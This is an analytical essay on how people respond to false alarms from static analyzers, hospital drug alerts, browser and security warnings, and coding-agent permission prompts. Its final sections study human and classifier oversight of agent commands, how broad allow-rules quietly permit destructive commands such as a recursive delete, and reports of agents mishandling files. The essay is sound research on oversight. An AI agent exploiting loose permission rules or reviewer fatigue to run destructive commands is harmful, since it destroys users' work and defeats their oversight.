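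The click rate doesn't count warnings that developers ignore without clicking anything, even though these are effective false positives by definition. In early 2018, developers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day and "Please fix" more than 5,000 times. Those numbers give a rate just below 5%, the same as the overall effective false-positive rate Google later published. If the published figure comes from clicks, it leaves out every warning that developers silently skipped. Clicks can also make an analyzer look worse than it is, since many developers fix a problem before a reviewer can click "Please fix".

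Developers' requests are better evidence that Tricorder won back their trust. Teams asked for more analyzers, and by January 2018 about 2,500 projects had switched on at least one that Google didn't run by default. An analyzer that suggests more readable Java code was optional at first because people feared it would be noisy, but users later wanted more of its results.

Tricorder changed the timing, speed and quality of warnings all at once, so we can't tell from its success how much the ceiling contributed. FindBugs also posted its warnings in code review, and developers still lost confidence in it, so good timing was evidently not enough. The comparison is only partial, though, because the FindBugs trial had other problems, including delayed results and old warnings that it mislabeled as new.

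Google also stopped letting each developer hide unwanted warnings. Developers complained immediately, which revealed faults that the analyzers' maintainers hadn't known about while developers could hide the warnings. A C++ analyzer had been checking files in another language, Objective-C, and producing nonsense. An analyzer for web pages was wrong so often that most people who wrote web pages had hidden its warnings, and Google switched it off.

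### The same analysis at a different moment

Facebook came closer to isolating the effect of timing. Its analyzer, Infer, follows values from one function to another and reports faults such as likely crashes. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes its first deployment there. Infer ran once a night on the whole Android app, and the team assigned 20 to 30 of the issues it found to the developers best placed to resolve them. Developers acted on almost none of these issues, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false.

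The team then had Infer comment on each code change during review. The analysis and its false-positive rate stayed the same, but the share of reported issues that developers fixed rose from near zero to more than 70%.

Facebook's developers gave two explanations. The first is that a nightly report makes developers put aside their current work to recall the code in the report, whereas during review the author is already thinking about the code. The second is that reports about existing code often reach the wrong person, because whoever introduced the fault may have left the company, while a comment on a new change reaches the person who just wrote it.

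Engineers also have to fit late warnings in with their other work. According to Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), warnings that arise after a change has been merged usually become tasks in a list, and one engineer can easily have hundreds of these. A serious task can get lost among noisy, unimportant ones.

Timing may not account for the whole jump in Infer's fix rate, because the two deployments reported different faults. The nightly run covered the whole app, including old faults that had caused no obvious trouble, while the review comments covered only new ones. When Google surveyed developers about faults its Java analyzer had found, they considered 74% of those flagged during compilation to be real problems, compared with 21% of those in code already merged. Testing and review catch many serious faults before a merge, so those that remain tend to matter less. The first Infer deployment was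 also small. Still, a rise from almost nothing to 70% is hard to explain without timing, so a low fix rate alone doesn't show that developers distrust an analyzer.

### Correct reports that developers called false

Coverity, a company that sells a static analyzer, had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) describes what its staff saw at those companies. When more than about 30% of reports were false, people ignored the analyzer and missed real bugs among the false reports. Users who had lost trust then labeled complicated real bugs as false, which lowered their trust further. The earliest reports mattered most, because people tended to dismiss the whole product if about the first three were false.

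True reports could start the same decline if users didn't understand them. In one sales meeting, Coverity's analyzer had correctly reported that the body of a loop could never run. A programmer called this a false positive, saying that a loop always runs at least once. Others insisted that C lets a program write one position past the end of an array, which it does not.

Coverity's customers judged for themselves whether each alarm was right, whereas researchers in the laboratory experiments usually told participants. The customers' trust therefore depended on how precise the analyzer seemed to them, and they could lose trust in it even if it made no mistakes.

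Bessey and colleagues describe a business from memory, and their 30% is an impression. Guo and Engler give firmer numbers from Linux project records in *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports*. They followed 2,125 Coverity reports from 2006 and 2007 and noted which ones developers had examined and classified. When developers had marked a report in a file as a true bug, they examined 67% of the reports on that file in the next scan, compared with 56% when they had marked one as false.

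The share of reports that developers examined fell most for the two kinds of check with the most false positives, from 72% in the first scan to 37% and 41% in later scans. Across all kinds of check, it fell from 63% to 59%. Meyer's account of compliance predicts this, but false alarms can't be the only cause, because the share also fell for one of the most accurate checks, from 65% to 48%. Whether somebody looks after a file also matters. When developers had looked at none of a file's previous reports, they examined only 50% of the next ones, fewer than after a false alarm.

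Other complaints about analyzers have little to do with accuracy. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had used these tools, 16 of them professional developers at one large company. All 20 considered the tools beneficial, but 19 said that many tools gave too little information about what was wrong, why it mattered or what to do about it. Fourteen criticized how the tools presented their output, including the large number of warnings. Some said false positives would bother them less if the results were easier to sort through. One participant remembered scrolling through a long list of FindBugs warnings without any context, which looked to him like "a bunch of junk". The sample is small, but it shows that developers can consider a tool useful and still avoid using it.

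### Teams that accept more false alarms

A strict limit on false alarms makes less sense when a missed bug could do serious harm. Distefano and colleagues say that Facebook accepts more false alarms for possible crashes in its mobile apps than for advice on style, and still more for threats to security or privacy. Facebook's security analyzer, Zoncolan, traces data from untrusted sources, such as a web form, to sensitive operations. In one example, an attacker could change a value in a form so that submitting it deleted a user's account.

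Facebook limits the effect of the extra false alarms by sending them to specialists. Security engineers see everything that Zoncolan finds in the existing code. Once they have tested a category thoroughly and filtered out enough false alarms, Facebook may also run it on new changes, but most findings still go first to a security engineer on duty, who decides whether to block the change. Zoncolan posts comments directly to ordinary developers only for the most accurate categories. About a third of the categories ran on new changes at the time, but over six months they caught 211 severe problems, compared with 122 that engineers found by searching the existing code.

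Google makes a similar exception. Its code search tool can show results from noisier analyzers, and dedicated cleanup teams review them. Staff acted on nearly 80% of Zoncolan's findings, so even the specialists were using a fairly accurate tool. Neither company's experience is evidence that people will keep reading reports when most are false alarms.

Ordinary developers will also accept a lower success rate if the fault is hard to find any other way. Facebook's RacerD looks for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time and at least one of them changes it. Data races are hard to reproduce. Engineers who were about to reorganize the Android app asked for RacerD before it was ready. They and their colleagues fixed only about half of what it reported, but said they appreciated the reports. Under Google's definition, the other half would be effective false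 positives, about five times as many as Google allows.

Coverity, by contrast, left checks for similar faults out of its product for many years. It could find the faults without much trouble, but so many customers couldn't follow the explanations. Facebook's engineers had a reason to make the effort to understand such reports, since they were about to write code in which data races were likely.

### The faults that go unreported

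Analyzer builders often achieve high precision by suppressing uncertain warnings. Bessey and colleagues say that Coverity usually preferred reporting fewer false positives to finding more bugs. Distefano and colleagues point out that an analyzer misses real bugs if its builders set it to ignore doubtful paths through a program.

A ceiling on false alarms can rule out an analyzer that saves developers a lot of time. Suppose, as in the earlier hypothetical, that each fault caught saves 120 minutes, each check takes 10, and each false alarm wastes 5 more. If an analyzer makes 100 findings, 70 of them correct, and developers investigate them all, they save 8,400 minutes and spend 1,150, a net gain of about 121 hours. But 30% of the findings are false, which is well over Google's ceiling. Removing the analyzer makes sense only if its false alarms would lead developers to neglect enough good warnings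 from other analyzers to cancel that gain. The Linux records suggest that some such neglect happens, but they don't show how much time developers lose as a result.

Google also gave up coverage. Its analyzers rarely look beyond a single function, partly because more ambitious methods would need a lot of work to reduce their false positives. Facebook looked at the bugs its developers fixed in 2017 and found that, for data races, security problems and one common cause of crashes, more than half involved several functions, so analyzers like Google's would have missed them.

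Companies have trouble weighing such losses because they can't see them. Someone annoyed by a false alarm clicks a button or complains, but nobody complains about a miss until the fault does damage, and even then people may not connect it to the analyzer. An early research version of Coverity's tool had a bug that made it skip most uses of arrays, and its builders didn't notice for more than nine months. Facebook counts the Zoncolan misses that come to light through security reviews, serious incidents and rewards for outsiders who report vulnerabilities. It had found about 11, but it doesn't try to estimate the miss rate. A company that adjusts its analyzers mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to make them report too few faults.

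Customers sometimes objected even when an analyzer got better at finding errors. After one company had fixed about half of the 2,400 errors that Coverity's analyzer reported, it installed a newer version, which reported 3,600. The manager was angry that the count had gone up and that the old version had missed so much. Some customers stopped upgrading.

These companies all measured whether developers acted on warnings, but not how they treated code that received none. Their records therefore can't show whether precise warnings also made developers complacent about unflagged code.

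### Analyzers on AI-written code

One of the main reasons for showing warnings during review is that the author still has the code in mind. That is less true when an agent wrote the code, so the developer could take longer to investigate a warning and could more easily reject a correct one.

AI-written code may also have different faults from human-written code. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, compared 7,223 C++ programs written by three AI models with 1,695 written by people for the same programming-contest problems. They ran two static analyzers, Cppcheck and Clang-Tidy, on every program. They also ran programs on the contests' public test inputs with sanitizers, which detect errors as they happen, such as writing outside a block of memory. They also used ESBMC, a model checker that searches mathematically for any input that could cause such an error,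 but follows each loop for only a limited number of rounds.

| Check | AI-written programs flagged | Human-written programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cppcheck | 34–46%, depending on the model | 45% |
| Clang-Tidy | 28–34%, depending on the model | 59% |
| Sanitizers (programs that compiled) | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| ESBMC (programs on which it reached a verdict) | 56.9% | 60.1% |

The AI-written programs looked about as safe as the human-written ones, or safer, in the static analyzers' results, but they produced errors in the sanitizer runs 3.6 times as often. Mahmud and colleagues adjusted for how many tests each program passed and for many programs solving the same problem, and still found that the odds of such an error were about twice as high for AI-written programs. Most of Cppcheck's findings concerned code quality, and longer programs had more findings whether a human or an AI wrote them.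 A team that used these analyzers to decide whether AI-written code needed extra scrutiny would have concluded that it did not.

The sanitizers and ESBMC also flagged mostly different programs. Of the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280. Both flagged only 120, or 7% of the programs flagged by either. Much of the gap arose because ESBMC ran out of time on, or could not process, 438 of the 537 programs that only the sanitizers flagged. Some of ESBMC's alarms also depended on inputs that the contest rules exclude, and a developer might reasonably call those alarms false.

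ESBMC's passes are no more reassuring if we leave out the programs it couldn't decide. The sanitizers found errors in 99 of the 882 programs that ESBMC had passed (11%) and in 120 of the 1,280 it had flagged (9%). In one of the passed programs, a counter grew too large after about two billion rounds of a loop, but ESBMC had checked only the first ten.

These were short contest solutions from open-weight models much weaker than those behind current coding agents, so the error rates may not apply to an agent's work on a large codebase. The danger of relying on one kind of check depends less on the model, because the sanitizers and ESBMC also overlapped little on human-written programs.

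## What do override rates in medicine and computer security show?

Hospitals and security teams often measure how people treat alarms by the override rate, which is the share of alarms that people dismiss. This rate can exceed 90%, but it can be the same for someone who judges every alarm correctly, someone who dismisses alarms at random, and someone who ignores every correct alarm.

Suppose a checker raises 100 alarms and only 10 are correct, so its precision is 10%. Three developers could each dismiss 90 of them:

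| Developer | False alarms dismissed (of 90) | Correct alarms dismissed (of 10) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every alarm perfectly | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| Dismisses nine in ten at random | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Acts only on false alarms | 80 | 10 | 90% |

These developers override 0%, 90% and 100% of correct alarms, respectively. That share is the informative figure, and it is most useful when compared with the share of false alarms that the same person overrides. The random developer overrides 90% of both kinds, so isn't telling them apart.

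If the override rate is higher than the share of alarms that were false, people must have dismissed some correct alarms. For example, if 90 of 100 alarms were false and a developer dismissed 96, at least six of those dismissed were correct. In general, with override rate *o* and precision *p*, people dismissed at least (*o* − (1 − *p*)) / *p* of the correct alarms. If that number is negative, the minimum is zero.

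### Which hospital alerts did doctors override?

When a doctor enters a prescription, many hospital computer systems check it and warn of problems such as an allergy, an overdose or a dangerous combination of drugs. In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. The research grew out of complaints at a Rotterdam hospital, where doctors admitted that they often confirmed an order without reading the alert (van der Sijs, 2009, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*).

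Doctors don't treat all alerts alike, though. At one hospital in the review, they overrode 90% of alerts overall but only 27% of those for serious overdoses.

A few studies also judged whether each alert was correct. One, from a New York teaching hospital, covered alerts about doses for patients with kidney problems. In another, from an emergency department in Seoul, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed patients' records for 382 alerts (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*). Only 28 alerts were correct, and doctors overrode 15 of those.

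| | New York | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 61% | 7% |
| Override rate | 68% | 93% |
| Share of correct alerts that doctors overrode | 48% | 54% |
| Share of false alerts that doctors overrode | almost 100% | 96% |

(The last New York figure follows from the others. Of every 100 alerts, doctors overrode 68, about 29 of them correct. The other 39 account for all the false ones.)

The two override rates are 25 percentage points apart, but doctors at both hospitals overrode about half of the correct alerts. They weren't dismissing alerts at random, because then the Seoul doctors would have overridden about 26 of the 28 correct ones.

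These figures are rough. Park and colleagues chose medications whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the results don't describe the whole hospital. Their reviewers settled disagreements by discussion, but at first they agreed only moderately on which alerts were correct, and less on whether doctors had responded well.

Researchers also disagree about what makes an alert correct. Van der Sijs and colleagues call an alert appropriate if it is accurate for that patient, even if it doesn't help the doctor. Park and colleagues also require that it help the doctor, which lowers precision. Under the looser standard, overriding a correct alert can be the right decision. In one study in the 2006 review, doctors overrode many valid alerts, and reviewers agreed with their decisions 95.6% of the time.

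Many hospital studies report the share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found shares from 29% to 100%. This share can be high even when doctors override most of the alerts that matter. In Seoul, doctors overrode more than half of the correct alerts, yet 340 of their 355 overrides (96%) were justified because false alerts far outnumbered correct ones.

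Computer logs can also make doctors seem more compliant than they are. According to the logs, the Seoul doctors had accepted 182 of the 382 alerts. Patients' records showed that the doctors had overridden at least 155 of these by entering the same prescription again within 48 hours.

Overrides seldom led to harm that doctors could have prevented. In three studies that van der Sijs discusses, adverse drug events followed between 2.3% and 6% of overridden alerts. Two of the studies also judged whether the events were preventable, and found that preventable events followed 0.8% of overrides in one study and none in the other. But a low rate of harm doesn't prove that doctors were paying attention, because a later mistake or correction in the pharmacy or on the ward can keep a bad order from harming the patient.

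A rising override rate is also ambiguous. At one hospital, doctors overrode about 50% of drug-allergy alerts at first and about 75% five years later. They may have grown tired of the alerts, but the rate could also have risen because the hospital's allergy records filled up with vague or outdated entries. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to track responses to correct alerts over the whole period. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found high override rates for drug-interaction alerts but no consistent measure of fatigue.

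### Browser warnings

Some browser warnings are almost always correct, so their override rate is easier to interpret. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded responses to more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Both browsers used a Google list of sites that spread harmful software (malware) or trick people into giving away passwords (phishing). The list had so few false alarms that the override rate for warnings based on it is close to the override rate for correct warnings alone.

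| Warning | Firefox users who clicked through | Chrome users who clicked through |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Site's identity not verified | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded the malware and phishing warnings. Part of the difference between Chrome's and Firefox's override rates may come from reputable websites that accidentally loaded an advertisement from a dangerous address. Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, while Firefox silently blocked the advertisement. Akhawe and Felt suspect that Chrome users didn't believe warnings about sites they trusted. The share of Chrome users who clicked through malware warnings varied between 11% and 25% from week to week, although the warning's design stayed the same.

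The identity warnings in the last row are harder to interpret. A website proves its identity with a digital certificate, and the browser warns the user if the certificate fails a check. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have forgotten to renew the certificate, and the browser usually can't tell which. Akhawe and Felt couldn't count the false alarms, so many of the Chrome users who clicked through may have been right to do so.

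They considered five reasons why Chrome users clicked through these warnings so much more often:

- **Effort.** Firefox required three clicks to get past the warning and Chrome only one. Akhawe and Felt doubt that this mattered much, because 84% of Firefox users who made the first two clicks also made the third. Chrome's malware warning also took more clicks than Firefox's, yet more users got past it.
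- **Appearance.** Firefox showed a picture of a policeman and used the word "untrusted".
- **Blocked sites.** Chrome didn't let users past the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal. Users would probably have heeded many of these warnings, but the click-through rate leaves them out. This could explain up to 15 of the 37 points between the browsers.
- **Remembered choices.** By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked every time. Suppose someone turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning. Firefox would record one click-through in two warnings (50%), and Chrome nine in ten (90%).
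- **Different users.** Chrome users may simply take more risks, but Akhawe and Felt think this explains only a few points.

The Firefox figure for identity warnings is also less certain than the others, since it comes from fewer than 11,000 warnings in test versions of the browser.

Google later redesigned Chrome's identity warning to steer users towards the safe choice, and the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. The redesign didn't make the warnings more accurate, so the old design had probably contributed to many of the overrides. The increase doesn't show that users became better at recognizing real attacks, because some of the additional people who turned back were probably avoiding harmless sites.

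### Reasonable discounting

People may override an alarm because they have good reason to think it is wrong, because they have seen it so often that they no longer notice it, or because they have no time to check. These causes need different remedies. More time won't help someone who is already right to ignore the alarm. People who have stopped reading an alarm may keep ignoring it even after it is made more precise.

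The evidence for reasonable discounting is the strongest. The doctors in New York and Seoul overrode nearly all the false alerts but only about half of the correct ones, and much of their overriding was therefore sound. Doctors also have information that the alert system lacks. Poly and colleagues reported that doctors' most common reasons for overriding alerts included that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds that clinicians accepted a drug-interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had already received the drug.

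Computer security analysts, who watch an organization's networks for signs of attack, discount alarms for similar reasons. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centers and interviewed 21 from seven centers. The title's figure is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that were false, and other estimates varied widely. One person surveyed said 1 in 100 of the alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

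Many of these alarms had detected what they were designed to detect, but the activity was legitimate, so analysts called them "benign triggers". One company sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". Attackers use the same words in a command that deletes part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm. The analysts couldn't switch the alarm off, because it might detect a real attack. As with the harmless FindBugs warnings, the precision of such an alarm depends on whether we count a detection as correct when nobody needs to act on it.

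Analysts also trusted an alarm more when they understood it. They had little respect for commercial tools that gave no reason for an alarm, and more respect for rules they had written themselves for a particular network.

Discounting alarms becomes dangerous on the rare occasion when an attack is real. In 2013, attackers stole customers' card details from the American retailer Target. The company's new detection software detected the malware and raised an alarm. A security team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been skeptical. A single incident can't show how often analysts make this mistake, or whether the Minneapolis team was skeptical or just busy.

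### Habituation

Habituation means that people respond less to something because they have encountered it repeatedly. It can happen even if every alarm is correct. To show habituation, researchers need to track responses to one kind of alarm over time while its precision stays the same.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two rival explanations for alert fatigue, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. One was habituation, which they call desensitization. The other was overload, in which clinicians receive too much information to pick out what matters. The data covered about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

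The results fit overload better. Clinicians who received more than about three reminders per visit accepted 16% of them, while other clinicians accepted 27%. After adjusting for other differences between clinicians, Ancker and colleagues found that each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of acceptance. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-point rise in a clinician's share of repeats, meaning reminders they had already received about the same patient that year. The results for drug alerts were less clear, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate had little room to fall.

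To test for habituation, the researchers followed six new reminders for at least six months each. If clinicians were getting used to them, acceptance should have peaked early and then fallen. This happened with only one, a reminder about flu vaccinations for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

This is weak evidence against habituation. Six reminders are very few, and the clinicians typically received more than 4,000 a year. They may have stopped noticing reminders in general before the new ones appeared.

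The finding about repeats is also inconclusive. A repeat is more familiar to clinicians than a new reminder, but it also gives them less information, because they have already made a decision about it. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, and 52% when they had accepted it. This looks partly like clinicians sticking to their earlier decisions, though some may just accept more reminders than others.

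Other studies do show patterns that habituation would produce. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which doctors received alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial. The doctors' response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. But they may have learned that many of the alerts weren't useful, which would be discounting rather than habituation.

Chrome's identity warnings raise the same difficulty. The most common certificate error, an unrecognized issuer, accounted for 56% of the warnings, and users clicked through 82% of those. Expired certificates accounted for 18%, and users clicked through 57% of those. Users also clicked through the more common error faster, getting past about half of those warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

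Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue. But the common error may also be harmless more often. A site whose owner issued its certificate can produce the same warning on every visit, and regular visitors may know that the site is safe. Akhawe and Felt doubt that the type of website explains the difference, because Firefox users went ahead at similar rates for every kind of error. However, those users had already clicked twice to get past the warning, so most had probably decided to go ahead.

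### Lack of time

Doctors and analysts often say they are too busy to check alarms. In their review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that lack of time was one reason for overriding alarms. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a doctor described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and being asked to update the patient's resuscitation status. The request was relevant but came at the wrong moment, so it wasn't a priority. Some security centers judge analysts by the number of cases they close, which rewards quick decisions.

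The number of alarms can make careful checking impossible. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million network alerts from one security operations center over four years, about 79,000 a day. Spending ten seconds on each would take nearly 220 hours of work per day. A center with this many alerts has to let software filter out most of them before a person sees them, so analysts never judge the ones it removes.

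People complain about time pressure much more often than they measure it. Ancker and colleagues found no link between how often clinicians accepted alerts and how many patients or visits they had in a year. But yearly totals don't show whether a clinician was rushed when an alert appeared, and the study had no data on that. The best evidence still comes from a laboratory experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which participants ignored more alarms when their other task was more demanding.

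### Applying this to developers

Developers have good reason to discount alarms from an imprecise checker, but when they use coding agents, they may be worse at choosing which alarms to dismiss. Doctors and security analysts often overrode alarms because they knew the patient or the network, whereas a developer may know little about code that an agent wrote. Users can judge blocked commands more easily because they usually know what they asked for. Someone who explicitly told an agent to delete a folder, for example, has good reason to override a block on that command.

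Dismissing alarms without reading them can be reasonable. Under the hypothetical figures used earlier, a finding was worth showing to a developer only if it had more than a 12% chance of being correct. If a reviewer had the Seoul system's 7% precision, a developer would save time overall by ignoring all its comments. But ignoring every warning would be reckless if the warnings were about commands that could destroy weeks of work.

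Technical skill may not make people more careful. Akhawe and Felt consider Linux users more technically skilled on average, yet in their data, Firefox users on Linux clicked through 18% of malware warnings and 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 7% and 9% on Windows. The lower risk of malware on Linux could explain the difference for malware warnings, but Linux doesn't protect users from phishing. In Chrome, however, Linux users clicked through fewer malware warnings than Windows users did.

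Repeated warnings are likely to be a problem for developers too. An agent may run the same checker many times during a task, and each run can repeat a warning that the developer has already dismissed. If developers ignore it, whether through habituation or because they have already made a decision about it, they could miss a code change that makes the warning correct.

To find out whether its developers ignore too many alarms, a team needs to judge a sample of them, as the hospital reviewers did. The sample should include both alarms that developers acted on and alarms they dismissed. From dismissed alarms alone, the team could work out how many overrides were justified, but not what share of the correct alarms developers had overridden. The team should also check what happened after each alarm, because a developer might accept a block on an agent's command and then run the same command by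 hand, as the Seoul doctors did when they re-entered their prescriptions.

Override rates are especially hard to interpret for permission prompts, which appear before harmless actions as well as dangerous ones. Users approve nearly all of these prompts, but if nearly all the actions are harmless, a user who read every prompt carefully would also approve nearly all of them.

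## Do developers read the permission prompts of coding agents?

Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that in Manual mode, Claude Code shows a permission prompt before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. For example, before running `npm test`, which starts a project's tests, Claude Code shows the user the command. The user can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and tell Claude Code not to ask again. Prompts for shell commands now often also include an option to approve the command and switch the session to auto mode.

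Claude Code reads files and runs commands that only display information, such as `ls` and `grep`, without asking for approval, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. Its prompts therefore mostly concern actions that could change something.

Choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command permanently allows that command in the same project. For file edits, the permission lasts until the session ends. Users can also write broader rules, which may permit more than they seem to. For example, `devbox run` starts other programs, so a rule that allows every command beginning with `devbox run` also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, a command to delete everything in the current folder. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts.

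Most prompts in commercial agents show the raw command on a single line, which *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) considers the least informative presentation. A user can read the whole command and still not know what it will do. The paper gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. The paper also examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt told them too little (a few reports involved both). Incident reports can't show how often the same habits cause no trouble.

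### What approval rates can show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97% and inferred that many users were approving prompts by reflex, although it conceded that most were probably for safe, routine commands.

That concession weakens the inference considerably. Suppose users see 10,000 prompts, of which 10 are for dangerous commands:

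| User | Dangerous commands refused (of 10) | Harmless commands refused (of 9,990) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt and refuses only dangerous commands | 10 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses some commands because the agent is on the wrong track, but misses every danger | 0 | 300 | 97% |

The approval rates of the perfect reviewer and the user who reads none of the prompts differ by a tenth of a percentage point. The user with the lowest approval rate stops no more dangerous commands than the one who reads none of the prompts.

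Nobody has published the share of permission prompts that are dangerous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. A user who refused only those actions would still approve more than 99%. The share among permission prompts could be higher, because the sample includes actions that need no approval, such as file reads.

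The change from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Refusals fell from 7% to 3%, and users may have become more careless. But agents may also have proposed fewer unwanted commands, or the two figures may cover different groups of users. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure.

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the task and writes a plan before editing any code. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that they examine plans more closely. They may well do so, but a plan also gives them more to object to. If each step had a 3% chance of drawing an objection, and one objection was enough to reject the plan, users would reject about 39% of 16-step plans.

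Refusing a plan also serves a different purpose, since the user can choose "No, keep planning" and then tell the agent what to change. Many rejections are therefore probably an ordinary part of drafting. The 39% is still evidence that Claude Code users don't simply approve whatever the agent proposes.

Their settings are stronger evidence that they don't read every command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode, which skips almost all prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. A quarter of interactive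 sessions started in bypass mode.

A standing rule approves commands that the user hasn't seen yet, so we can't explain these choices as correct judgments that the prompts were harmless. Some of the choices may still be sensible. Anthropic's documentation tells people to use bypass mode only in an isolated environment where the agent can't do damage, and some users presumably follow that advice, though Anthropic doesn't report how many.

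### One dangerous command in each session

Testing whether people read prompts requires a prompt that they clearly should refuse. For the announcement that made auto mode the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in the text but as "paid developers" in the caption of its results chart. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

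Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's action classifier.

Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

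| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Blocking every command that either the human reviewer or the classifier rejected would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier would have stopped alone, and the other 110 dangerous commands would still have run.

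The human reviewers added so little partly because they did worst on the commands the classifier missed. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, and the combined figure would have been 90.5%. Both may have missed some commands because those commands looked harmless.

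This calculation assumes that testers would behave the same way if they knew a classifier was also checking. They might read the prompts even less carefully. If the classifier filtered out most of the harmless prompts, they might read the remaining ones more carefully.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed about the same throughout.

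Alarm fatigue would produce this decline, but so would a reasonable expectation, after 50 harmless prompts, that the next one is harmless too. People who click quickly may also get through more prompts, which would make them a larger share of the testers who had seen 50 prompts than of those who had seen five. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random or whether it compared similar testers.

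We also can't tell how well testers distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones, because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts they refused. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, they had some ability to spot danger early in the session, when they refused 17% of dangerous commands, but almost none late in the session, when they refused 5%.

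### How far the experiment applies to real work

With 1,053 participants, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two points either way. The larger doubts are that the study was artificial and that Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify a new default. Anthropic also calls the commands clearly dangerous but doesn't list them, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

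The testers were also working in somebody else's test environment, where a destructive command would not have harmed them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. People may well be more careful with their own code and their employer's database. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

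Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result can't show whether one person in seven reads every prompt or everyone reads one prompt in seven. The difference matters when deciding who should give up manual approval, because Anthropic said in its March account that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

Two experiments outside software found that people refused far more bad actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people, who approved or refused every action, refused about 60% of those that went too far.

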